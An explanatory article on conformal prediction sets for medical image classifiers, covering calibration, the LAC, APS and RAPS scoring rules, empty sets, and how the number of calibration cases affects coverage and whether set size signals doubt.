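# Prediction sets for medical image classifiers, and what their size says about doubt

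## What a prediction set is and why its size might matter

A prediction set is a list of labels that a classifier returns for one image instead of a single label. In medical imaging, the labels are diagnoses. The people who build the classifier choose beforehand how often the list may leave out the true diagnosis, for example one time in ten, and use labelled cases to tune the lists to that rate. Some images get a list of one label and others a list of several. Researchers commonly read a long list as a sign of doubt, which has led to the proposal that, for safety, clinicians should look hardest at the images with the longest lists.

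A dark spot in a photograph of a patient's back could be a nevus (an ordinary mole) or a melanoma, the most dangerous form of skin cancer, which doctors can cure if they find it early. An ordinary classifier returns one label and a probability, perhaps "nevus, 0.70". A classifier that returns prediction sets might give {nevus, melanoma} for this photograph and {nevus} for a more obvious mole. These outputs are invented, but *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar illustration. Its single answer is basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, at 0.51. Its prediction set, which is allowed to miss the true diagnosis 10% of the time, contains basal cell carcinoma (0.51), squamous cell carcinoma (0.27) and seborrheic keratosis (0.13), a harmless growth. A doctor who sees only the single answer learns that the leading diagnosis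 is barely more likely than not, while the set also shows that the second most likely diagnosis is another cancer.

### Why the probabilities alone are not enough

A classifier's probabilities come from the last step of its network. The network computes a raw score $z$ for each possible label, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

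Here $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose there are only two labels, nevus and melanoma, with raw scores of 2 and 0. Nevus then gets a probability of 0.88. If both scores double, to 4 and 0, its probability rises to 0.98. Doubling the scores adds no information about the image and leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but the higher probability looks much more reassuring.

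Training tends to stretch the scores in this way. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It keeps falling as that probability approaches one, well after the network has the label right. Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran (2023), in *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification*, link this loss to overconfident predictions, meaning probabilities higher than the classifier's accuracy.

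In a well-calibrated classifier, confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) cite the standard finding by Guo and colleagues in 2017 that the networks of the time were systematically overconfident. But Hekler and colleagues found that newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs from the web. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094 because its probabilities were too low. Temperature scaling, a correction that divides all the raw scores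 by one number, reduced its ECE to 0.016. On badly distorted images, such corrections could leave a network worse calibrated than before, and the findings from web photographs carried over poorly to four biomedical datasets.

The evidence suggests that models tend to be overconfident on medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested general-purpose models from three families on written questions about medical images. All of them were overconfident, and larger models did no better. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites Kompa and colleagues for the stronger view that medical image classifiers stay overconfident even after correction. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,600 experiments on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, using newer models that link images with text. No correction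 method was reliable both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. In 30 comparisons, the ranking of the methods on the first kind of data never significantly predicted their ranking on the second.

A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be severely overconfident on the rare disease it is meant to detect. In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, May, Caton and Dondio (2026) trained two melanoma classifiers whose ECE was only 0.050 and 0.021, and lower still after they altered part of the training images. But their dataset had about 55 benign images for every melanoma. On such data, a classifier that gave every image the same 1.8% probability of melanoma would have an ECE near zero but would never find a melanoma.

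### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a method for building prediction sets that reach a chosen coverage even when the probabilities are wrong. *Coverage* is the share of cases whose true label is in the set. The *error rate*, written α, is the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label, so an α of 0.10 asks for 90% coverage. For an image $X$ with true label $Y$ and prediction set $C(X)$, the requirement is

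$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

and *set size* is the number of labels in $C(X)$. Developers meet the requirement with a *calibration set*, a batch of labelled cases that played no part in training, from which they compute a threshold for admitting labels. Simply adding labels until their probabilities sum to 0.90 would not do. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, point out that sets made in that way fall short of their coverage, because the probabilities are incorrect to begin with.

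The method needs one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new cases would not change their joint distribution. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this assumption.

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version of conformal prediction in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer described it fully in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Medical researchers were slow to adopt it. For *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (2022), Vazquez and Facelli searched the literature in April 2021 and found 14 clinical papers, excluding work on image analysis. Most of that work did not involve practising clinicians.

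Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the 90% is an average over all images and does not hold for a particular image. This average is called *marginal coverage*. *Conditional coverage* is the coverage within a defined part of the cases, such as one disease, one patient group or one set size, and it can be very different. For example, a clinic might have 1,000 patients, 950 with a nevus and 50 with a melanoma. If the sets contain the true label for 890 of the nevi and 10 of the melanomas, marginal coverage is 90%, but coverage for melanoma is 20%.

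Vazquez and Facelli recommend conformal prediction because a doctor can't judge from overall performance figures how confident to be in the prediction for one patient. The complaint is fair, but marginal coverage is also an overall figure. The size of the set varies from patient to patient, but the coverage guarantee doesn't require larger sets for harder images. Angelopoulos and colleagues make it a design aim that sets be smaller for easy images than for hard ones, which they call adaptiveness. As a counterexample, they mention a classifier that always returns five labels. It could reach the required coverage, but its set size would carry no information.

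### Ruling a disease in and ruling it out

A prediction set resembles a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, which a doctor narrows with questions and tests. Lu and colleagues argue that prediction sets suit clinical thinking for this reason. But a doctor draws up a differential from the history and the examination as well as the image, and may keep an unlikely disease on it because missing that disease would be deadly. A standard conformal set depends on the classifier's scores for the image, so a label with a low enough score drops out even if it stands for melanoma. The set can also include too many labels. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) compared prediction sets for cervical smears with the labels of four experts and found that the sets often included diagnoses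 the experts had not given.

A clinician can use a prediction set to *rule out* a disease, setting it aside because it is not in the set, or to *rule in* a disease, acting on it because it is. Lu and colleagues, who interviewed four clinicians, describe an example of each. When doctors suspect a stroke, they order a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the brain, because the usual clot-dissolving drug would make a bleed worse. In a crowded emergency department, staff want to rule in patients with one or more critical conditions so they can treat them first and let people with milder complaints leave.

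Ruling out a disease fails when the patient has it and the set omits it, so the safety of ruling out depends on coverage among patients with that disease. In the imaginary clinic above, a doctor who ruled out melanoma whenever the set omitted it would send home 40 of the 50 melanoma patients, even though marginal coverage held. Ruling in fails when the sets are so large that a dangerous disease appears in nearly all of them. If every set contained every possible label, melanoma would always be included and the doctor would have no reason to treat one patient before another. In their tests on skin photographs, Lu and colleagues counted a malignant case as a success for ruling in whenever the set contained the true diagnosis. Adding labels to a set can raise that score but never lower it, so the score should be reported with a measure of set size.

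### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Doubt about an image can have two causes. *Ambiguity*, or aleatoric uncertainty, lies in the image. The dark spot has features of both a nevus and a melanoma, and experts would disagree about it too. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that such disagreement among physicians makes the "true" labels themselves variable. *Unfamiliarity*, or epistemic uncertainty, is the doubt that should arise when the model did not train on images like this one, such as a rare tumour or a photograph from another kind of camera. More training data of the right kind can reduce unfamiliarity but not ambiguity. Authors use these terms differently. Lu and colleagues, for instance, apply "epistemic" to measures computed from softmax probabilities, which also respond to ambiguity.

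Prediction sets should be larger when the correct label is more ambiguous. When two labels have similar probabilities, a threshold that includes one will usually include the other. Hagos and colleagues showed this in a simulation with three well-separated groups of points, which a small network classified with 98.8% accuracy. They then moved the test points step by step towards one another. As the points neared the boundaries between groups, the sets grew until they included the remaining labels.

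A prediction set may not widen when an image is unfamiliar. Softmax probabilities add up to one over the classifier's labels whatever the image shows, and almost all of that probability can land on a single label. When Hagos and colleagues gave pictures of bone marrow cells to three networks trained on cervical smears, the sets widened for only one of the three.

### The safety claim and its weak point

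Set size is worth watching if large sets mark the images on which the model is likely to be wrong, because a clinician who sees a large set can then look harder, ask a colleague or order another test. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), a study of skin lesions, makes nearly this claim when it describes a set's length as indicative of how challenging the image is for the model. "Wrong" here means that the label with the highest probability is not the true one. The set can still serve its purpose in that case by including the true diagnosis as the second or third most probable label.

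There is some evidence that prediction sets tend to be larger when the classifier's first choice is wrong. Fayyad and colleagues built a classifier that chose among seven types of skin lesion and ranked the right one first for 86.7% of 1,103 test images. At an error rate of 0.10, with one common scoring rule, the sets held 2.84 labels on average when the first label was right and 5.54 when it was wrong. The difference is large, but these averages don't show how many of the wrong answers came with small sets.

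A classifier's confident errors are the dangerous ones. Suppose a dark spot is a melanoma and the classifier gives nevus a probability of 0.97. The prediction set will very likely be {nevus}, which is wrong but has only one label, so its size gives no sign of doubt. Conformal prediction uses whatever scores the classifier produces, and the calibration cases set one threshold for all images, so they cannot single out this one. The coverage guarantee doesn't rule out the error either, because it limits how many sets miss the true label, not which ones. If 600 of a clinic's 1,000 images receive one-label sets, all 100 of the misses that an α of 0.10 allows could be among them. One in six of the one-label sets would then be wrong, and a clinician who gave extra scrutiny only to large sets would overlook every miss.

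Sharifdeen and colleagues warn that ordinary probabilities can fail in the same way, because a confident but wrong prediction may never reach human review. Fayyad and colleagues found that their own classifier got some lesions wrong with low uncertainty, which in their measure means a small set. In the examples they show, these lesions were more prominent in the picture than those it got wrong with high uncertainty.

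## Building the sets from a trained classifier

Developers can add prediction sets to a trained classifier without changing it. They need a calibration set, a rule that scores how badly a label fits an image, and a few lines of code. Most of them use *split conformal prediction*, which splits the labelled cases into one part for training and another for calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the method to work by Harris Papadopoulos and others in 2002. The coverage guarantee holds for any scoring rule, but the rule strongly affects which images get large sets, and so whether a clinician sees any warning before an error.

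### The procedure

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases.
2. Run the classifier on each of these images and score its true label. A high score means that the classifier did badly. The simplest score is one minus the probability of the true label, $s(x,y) = 1 - p_y(x)$.
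3. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold, $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new image, score every possible label, and put in the set each label that scores no worse than the threshold: $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\}$.

Researchers call the simple score in step 2 LAC, after the "least ambiguous set-valued classifier" built on it.

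Suppose a clinic has 19 calibration photographs of skin lesions and a classifier with three labels: nevus, melanoma and keratosis (a harmless growth). At an α of 0.10, the rank is 20 × 0.90 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. The sorted scores might be 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.55, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.94. The last score is for a lesion whose true diagnosis got a probability of 0.06. The threshold is therefore 0.80. A label scores 0.80 or less when its probability is at least 0.20, so the set for a new photograph includes every label with at least that probability.

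### Why the coverage holds

The true label of a new photograph has a score, although nobody knows which score it is until the diagnosis is known. The set contains the true label exactly when this score is no higher than the threshold. Coverage is therefore the chance that the score is no higher than the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores, which is the threshold.

Put the new score in line with the 19 others, from smallest to largest. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. It is no higher than the 18th calibration score when it lands in one of the first 18, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, with $k$ for the rank from step 3 and $s_{(k)}$ for the calibration score at that rank,

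$$P(Y \in C(X)) = P(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The formula uses $n+1$ because it counts the new case along with the $n$ calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, taking 90% of 20 would give the 18th score and a coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%. The formula gives the 19th score and a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to coverage, so coverage also has an upper limit of $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Tied scores can push coverage above this limit, but not below the lower bound of $1-\alpha$.

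The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. Coverage from any particular set of 19 calibration cases could be well above or below 90%, which is one reason to use hundreds of cases.

The argument does not require a good classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would hold a random selection of labels, just large enough on average to reach the required coverage. With three labels and an α of 0.10, each label would be included 90% of the time, and the average set would hold 2.7 labels. Coverage would still be correct, but set size would be unrelated to the image.

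The argument holds only if steps 2 and 4 use the same score. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) propose a new score for skin and mouth lesions whose formula differs slightly between calibration cases and new images. They therefore claim formal coverage only for the standard sets, and use the sets built with the new score only to refine the classifier's decisions.

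### Three photographs

With a threshold of 0.80, a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.20. For image A, the classifier gives nevus 0.93, melanoma 0.04 and keratosis 0.03, so the set is {nevus}. For image B, the probabilities are 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, so all three labels enter, and a clinician can see that the classifier's output leaves the diagnosis uncertain.

Image C is the melanoma from the earlier example, where the classifier gives nevus a probability of 0.97. Melanoma's score is at least 0.97, far above the threshold, so the set is {nevus}, the same as for image A.

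Raising the threshold would not be a practical fix. To include melanoma in the set for image C, the developers would need a threshold of at least 0.97, which admits any label with a probability of 0.03 or more. Image A would then get all three labels too, as would most other images of ordinary moles.

### When the set is empty

Suppose the clinic buys a better classifier, and the 18th smallest calibration score is now 0.50. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.50 to enter the set. If the probabilities for the three photographs stay as they were, images A and C keep their single label, but image B gets none. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, note that a prediction set can contain zero, one or several labels. Here the empty set is a sign of doubt, because every diagnosis for image B has a lower probability than the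 true diagnosis had in 18 of the 19 calibration cases. Yet a program that sorted the day's photographs by set size, largest first, would put image B last.

An accurate classifier will almost inevitably produce some empty sets. With 999 calibration cases and an α of 0.10, coverage cannot exceed 90.1% on average unless scores are tied. If the classifier's first choice is right for 97% of images, then for at least 6.9% of images on average, the first choice is right but the set leaves it out. Under LAC, a set that leaves out the most probable label also leaves out all the others, so these sets are empty. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an ideal procedure with a perfect model returns the right label with probability 1 − α and an empty set the rest of the time.

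Many developers dislike empty sets and fill them with the classifier's first choice. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025), for example, allows no empty sets in any of its experiments. Filling them cannot lower coverage, so the guarantee still holds. But in the example, image B would then get {nevus}, the same set as image A, even though the classifier gives B a 0.31 probability of melanoma. This makes filling a poor choice for a tool whose set size is supposed to warn of doubt. A safer design would keep the empty set and show it to the clinician as a case the classifier could not settle.

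Filled sets may also help explain why coverage was higher than expected in Ghosh and colleagues' work. They calibrated LAC sets on 3,790 skin images with seven labels and an α of 0.20, so coverage should have been close to 80%. It was 89.9%, a gap far too wide to be chance with that many cases. Their classifier's first choice was right for 85.8% of the test images, so sets that always include the first choice must have at least that coverage. This would account for part of the excess, though a difference between the calibration and test images could also have contributed. Despite the high overall coverage, the sets contained the true label for only 77.4% of the melanomas.

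### APS: adding up the probabilities

LAC considers each label's probability separately. Angelopoulos and Bates say that it gives the smallest sets on average, but that it tends to cover easy groups of images more often than required and hard groups less often. In 2020, Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès proposed *adaptive prediction sets* (APS) as an alternative. APS ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities down to the label in question. If $p_{(1)}$ is the highest probability, $p_{(2)}$ the next, and $y$ is the label at rank $k$, its score is

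$$s(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{(j)}(x)$$

For image A, the running totals are 0.93 for nevus, 0.97 for melanoma and 1.00 for keratosis. For image B, the totals for the same labels are 0.48, 0.79 and 1.00. The plain rule admits every label whose total is at or below the threshold. If calibration gave a threshold of 0.95, image A gets {nevus} and image B gets {nevus, melanoma}.

Angelopoulos and Bates also give a modified rule that adds the label at which the total crosses the threshold. Under this rule, image A gets two labels and image B gets all three. Their formula uses the modified rule, but the code they print beside it uses the plain one, so the code will produce different sets from the formula.

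The modification prevents empty sets, which plain APS produces when the first label is so probable that its total exceeds the threshold. In image C, the total for nevus alone is 0.97, which is above the threshold of 0.95, so the plain rule leaves out nevus and every label after it. Under LAC, by contrast, a set is empty when no label is probable enough. A hospital that treated every empty set as a sign of doubt would therefore be right with LAC but wrong with plain APS, although in image C the mistake would happen to save the patient, who has melanoma.

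| Image and its true diagnosis | LAC, threshold 0.80 | LAC, threshold 0.50 | APS, plain rule, 0.95 | APS, crossing label added, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nevus | nevus | nevus | nevus | nevus, melanoma |
| B, uncertain | nevus, melanoma, keratosis | empty | nevus, melanoma | nevus, melanoma, keratosis |
| C, melanoma | nevus | nevus | empty | nevus |

None of the four versions puts melanoma in the set for image C.

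The plain APS score also rates a confident correct answer as worse than an unsure correct one. If A and B are both nevi, the correct label scores 0.93 for image A and 0.48 for image B, where higher is worse. When a classifier is right and nearly certain about most of its calibration images, those images score just below one, and the threshold ends up there too. If the classifier is unsure about a new image, the prediction set then needs almost every label to reach that threshold.

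The usual remedy is to multiply the label's own probability by a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 before adding it to the total. Scores for confident correct answers then spread out instead of crowding near one. Hirsch and Goldberger compared the two versions in *A Conformalized Learning of a Prediction Set* (2024), using small images from abdominal CT scans sorted into 11 organ classes. At an α of 0.10, the sets averaged 4.10 labels without the random number and 2.29 with it, and the smaller sets had slightly higher coverage (92.2% against 89.9%). The crowding of scores near one probably explains much of this difference.

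Because of the randomness, a doctor who submitted the same photograph twice could see melanoma on the list once and not the next time. With the threshold still at 0.95, melanoma enters the set for image A whenever $0.93 + 0.04u \le 0.95$, which is half the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the randomness of little practical importance because it changes a set by at most one label, and developers can switch it off if they accept slightly larger sets. That view is reasonable for a classifier with a thousand kinds of everyday object, but it is harder to accept when there are only three labels and the one affected is melanoma.

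### RAPS: a penalty on long lists

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed *regularised adaptive prediction sets* (RAPS) because APS produced very large prediction sets on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,000 labels. Hundreds of those labels get tiny probabilities for any photograph, and their order is mostly chance. If the true label ranks far down among these unlikely labels for 5% of the calibration images, APS must include many of them in its sets for new images to achieve 95% coverage.

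RAPS adds a penalty to labels far down the ranking:

$$s(x,y) = \rho_x(y) + u\,p_y(x) + \lambda\,(o_x(y) - k_{\text{reg}})^+$$

Here $\rho_x(y)$ is the total probability of all labels ranked above $y$, and $o_x(y)$ is the rank of $y$. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The developers choose λ, the size of the penalty, and $k_{\text{reg}}$, the rank after which it starts. If $k_{\text{reg}}$ is 5, the first five labels have no penalty, the sixth has a penalty of λ, and the penalty grows by λ with each label after that. With λ at zero, RAPS is the same as APS. With λ at one and $k_{\text{reg}}$ at 5, a set can hardly grow beyond five labels, because the sixth label's penalty alone is one, the most that the probabilities can add up to.

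Calibration cases get the same penalty, so the threshold adjusts and marginal coverage holds. Developers who tune λ and $k_{\text{reg}}$ need a separate batch of labelled cases, because tuning on the calibration set would break the exchangeability that the proof depends on.

On ImageNet, with α set to 0.10, APS sets averaged 19.7 labels and RAPS sets averaged 2.00 for ResNeXt-101, a network whose first choice was right for 79.3% of images. Both methods had 90% coverage. In a further comparison in the same work, LAC sets were smaller still, averaging 1.65 labels.

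Those figures are from 2020, and we can learn little from them about medical classifiers, most of which choose among a handful of diagnoses. With so few labels, there is no long tail of unlikely ones for RAPS to cut off. On Hirsch and Goldberger's CT images, sets from the randomised versions of APS and RAPS averaged 2.29 and 2.26 labels. On their other dataset, images of kidney cells in eight categories, the averages were 2.34 and 2.32. For a classifier with seven or eight diagnoses, RAPS probably won't make the sets much smaller than APS does.

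### Making the sets smaller

Later researchers have tried to shrink the sets without giving up coverage. One approach improves the probabilities before calibration. In *test-time augmentation*, the classifier examines several altered copies of each image, perhaps cropped, rotated or with more contrast, and the developers combine the results. Shanmugam and colleagues used 12 such alterations and learned how much weight to give each one:

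$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_m \theta_m\, z(a_m(x))\Big)$$

where $a_m$ is an alteration, $z$ stands for the classifier's raw scores and $\theta_m$ is the weight. They took 20% of the held-out cases to learn the weights and kept the rest for calibration, so that the guarantee still held. Blurring consistently got a weight of zero, while shifting the image and adjusting its contrast proved useful.

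The sets shrank by 10% on average when new images resembled the calibration images and by 14% when the researchers distorted the new ones. The largest reduction was about 30%. On ImageNet with RAPS, the average set shrank from 37.8 labels to 31.2 at an α of 0.01, and from 2.55 to 2.31 at an α of 0.10. Coverage did not fall. The method takes more computing time because the classifier must process every altered copy separately.

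The method also addresses an instability in ordinary sets. When Shanmugam and colleagues mirrored each ImageNet photograph, the size of the set changed for 75% of them at 99% coverage. Mirroring does not change what object is in the photograph, so it should not change the size of the set if size is a measure of doubt.

MIT CSAIL's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* introduces this work with a chest X-ray, on which fluid around the lungs can look like pus or blood inside them, but the experiments used images of everyday objects, wildlife and birds. Medical images need more care, because an alteration that is harmless for a bird can change a diagnosis. For example, the CT labels in Hirsch and Goldberger's dataset distinguish the left kidney from the right, and mirroring a scan would swap them. Results for the birds were inconsistent, and the researchers suspect this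 was because they had only 2,827 held-out images, compared with 25,000 or more for the other datasets. Many hospitals would have even fewer labelled images of a rare disease.

Hirsch and Goldberger gave every image its own threshold. They reasoned that a single threshold makes the sets for some images needlessly large. For each training case, they computed the APS score of the true label, which is the lowest threshold that would have included that label in the set. They then trained a small network to predict this score from the image's features alone.

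The predicted thresholds come with no guarantee, so the researchers calibrated them. They measured the difference between each predicted threshold and the real score in the held-out cases, then took the usual quantile of these differences. They did this separately for images where the classifier's top probability was above 1 − α and images where it was below. For a new image, they added the quantile for its group to the predicted threshold and listed labels until their total probability reached the corrected threshold.

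This gave modest gains over randomised RAPS. At an α of 0.10, the average set shrank from 2.32 labels to 2.21 for the kidney cells, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for the CT images. At an α of 0.05, the reductions were 6% for the kidney cells and 5% for the CT images. Part of the benefit was in coverage rather than size, since coverage for the CT images at an α of 0.10 was 93.5%, against 90.0% for RAPS. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels and the labels were organs and cell types, so the task was quite different from diagnosis. Hirsch and Goldberger report only average size and average coverage, which cannot show whether the method shortened the sets for images that needed long ones.

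### What smaller sets can cost on hard images

The scoring rule affects which sets miss the true label, and a rule that keeps sets small can concentrate the misses on the hardest images. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this on 20,000 ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-152 network, grouping the photographs by the rank the network gave the true label. All three rules below aimed at 90% coverage, and RAPS used a heavy penalty (λ = 1) on labels ranked after the fifth.

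| Rank of the true label | Images | APS: coverage, average size | RAPS: coverage, average size | LAC: coverage, average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 95%, 5.2 | 98%, 2.0 | 100%, 1.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 2,578 | 78%, 15.7 | 86%, 3.6 | 81%, 2.6 |
| 4 to 6 | 717 | 68%, 31.7 | 64%, 4.4 | 23%, 3.0 |
| 7 to 10 | 334 | 63%, 41.0 | 0%, 4.5 | 0%, 2.9 |
| 11 to 100 | 622 | 55%, 57.8 | 0%, 4.6 | 0%, 2.7 |
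| 101 to 1,000 | 81 | 23%, 96.7 | 0%, 4.7 | 0%, 2.4 |

LAC gave the smallest sets, and nearly all its misses were on photographs that the network had got wrong. For the 4,332 photographs in the lower five rows, LAC's sets omitted the true label about 48% of the time and APS's sets about 29% of the time. But the APS sets averaged 16 to 97 labels, which few people would read in full.

The size of the lists matters as much for safety as their coverage. Under APS, the average list grew steadily as the network's error got worse. Under LAC, it grew from 1.5 labels to 3.0, then shrank to 2.4 for the photographs the network got most badly wrong. A reader relying on the length of LAC's lists would have had less warning of the worst errors than of moderate ones.

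A heavy RAPS penalty also made larger sets less likely to contain the true label. In the same experiment, sets of four to six labels contained it 83% of the time, while sets with one label or none did so 93% of the time. With no penalty, the figures were 91% and 88%. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a light penalty when developers want similar coverage for small and large sets, and they offer a way to choose λ for that purpose rather than to minimize average set size.

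Test-time augmentation shortens prediction sets because it tends to move the true label up the ranking, for example from 200th place to 100th, so the set can include it with fewer wrong labels. Shanmugam and colleagues found that sets shrank most for classes that had the largest sets and for classes the classifier often got wrong. Coverage did not become more uneven across set sizes at an α of 0.01 or 0.05. However, the classifier's first choice changed from wrong to right in only 3% of the sets that shrank. Some of the other sets that shrank must belong to images the classifier still gets wrong, so a clinician would now see a smaller set for those images. Whether this makes a large set less useful as a warning of doubt depends on how much the sets for correctly classified images shrank as well.

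Medical evidence on this point is thin, but Ghosh and colleagues tested it on photographs of the mouth. Their classifier's categories included one between benign and malignant, for growths that might become cancer. When the classifier chose that category and the prediction set held another label, they switched the answer to the most probable other label. A cancer placed in the in-between category could therefore be corrected only if the set also included "cancer". Of 84 cancers, the classifier alone identified 45. With LAC sets the number rose to 57, with APS to 61 and with RAPS to 63. The researchers attribute the weaker result for LAC to its many one-label sets, which offered no alternative label. LAC's total is only four to six patients lower in one small test set, which doesn't establish a ranking of the rules, but the results do show how a shorter set can lead to a missed diagnosis.

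A team that makes a change to get smaller sets should therefore compare the average size before and after, and also separately check the images on which the classifier's first choice was wrong. For those images, it should measure how often the set still contains the true diagnosis and how much larger the sets are than those for other images.

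## Choosing the error rate and the number of calibration cases

Developers who calibrate a classifier must choose an error rate and the number of labelled cases to collect. These choices depend on each other because the promised coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as patients. A hospital, however, draws one calibration set, computes one threshold from it and uses that threshold for every patient until the next calibration. If the set happens to contain too many easy cases, the threshold will be too low, and coverage for all those patients will be lower than the hospital intended.

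### How far coverage can stray

Vovk worked out the size of this effect in 2012. If the cases are independent draws from one population and no scores are tied, the long-run coverage from a single calibration set of $n$ cases follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates give it as

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

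where the brackets mean rounding down. Its mean is $\mu = (n+1-l)/(n+1)$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(n+2)}$. With 50 cases and an α of 0.10, $l$ is 5, the mean is 90.2% and the standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is just under 1 point. The last column below gives the chance that a hospital aiming for 90% ends up with less than 85%.

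| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 20% |
| 50 | 4.1 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | under 0.01% |

Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

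A small calibration set also makes the size of the prediction sets unstable, as *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) points out. At the clinic with 19 calibration photographs, the threshold was the 18th smallest score, 0.80, and image B, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, got all three diagnoses. If the lesion with the worst score, 0.94, had been an easier one with a score of 0.30, the 18th smallest score would have been 0.67. A label would then have needed a probability of at least 0.33, and image B would have got only {nevus}, with no sign of doubt.

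### The critique by Kladny and colleagues

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to a common selling point of conformal prediction, that its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. They accept the mathematics but argue that the guarantee describes a hospital that recalibrates with fresh cases before each round of patients, which isn't practical for any hospital. A hospital that calibrates once needs good coverage given the calibration set it has, and the usual guarantee doesn't limit how low that coverage can be. They fear that inexperienced users will feel safe with calibration sets that are too small, and that patients will get late or wrong treatment as a result.

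They tested this on tissue images from colon slides, which a classifier sorted into nine types, two of them associated with cancer. They trained the classifier on 10,000 images and divided the rest in two. They took many separate calibration sets of 10 to 200 images from one part and measured the coverage each set produced on the other. Average coverage was above the 90% target at every set size, as the theory requires. But 19% of the 10-image sets gave coverage below 85%, and this shortfall disappeared only at 200 images.

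These results match the Beta distribution's predictions almost exactly. With 10 cases, the chance of coverage below 85% is $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%. The experiment therefore illustrates a known property of the method, not a new fault. Kladny and colleagues add the warning that medical users overlook this property.

They recommend conformal prediction when the calibration set is large enough, and want developers to rely on guarantees that hold for the specific calibration set they drew. They also call for methods that need fewer cases and for reporting standards that tell clinicians and regulators what to expect. They exclude some related methods from their criticism, such as PAC confidence sets and risk-controlling prediction sets, which already account for the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set.

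### Insuring against an unlucky calibration set

The best reply is that developers can buy protection against bad luck with a stricter threshold. They choose a second number, δ, for the risk they will accept that the calibration set lets them down, and require

$$P\big(\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where the probability is over calibration sets. Statisticians call this a *training-conditional* or PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With a δ of 0.05, 95% of the hospitals that followed the procedure would have coverage of at least 90%.

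To be more confident that coverage will reach the target, developers use a higher-ranked score as the threshold. With $n$ calibration cases and the $k$th smallest score as the threshold, coverage follows a Beta($k$, $n+1-k$) distribution, and developers choose the smallest $k$ that meets their requirement. With 100 cases, they would use the 91st smallest score under the standard rule and the 96th under the stricter one. The stricter rule raises average coverage to 95%, which makes the prediction sets larger. With 1,000 cases, average coverage only has to rise to about 91.5%.

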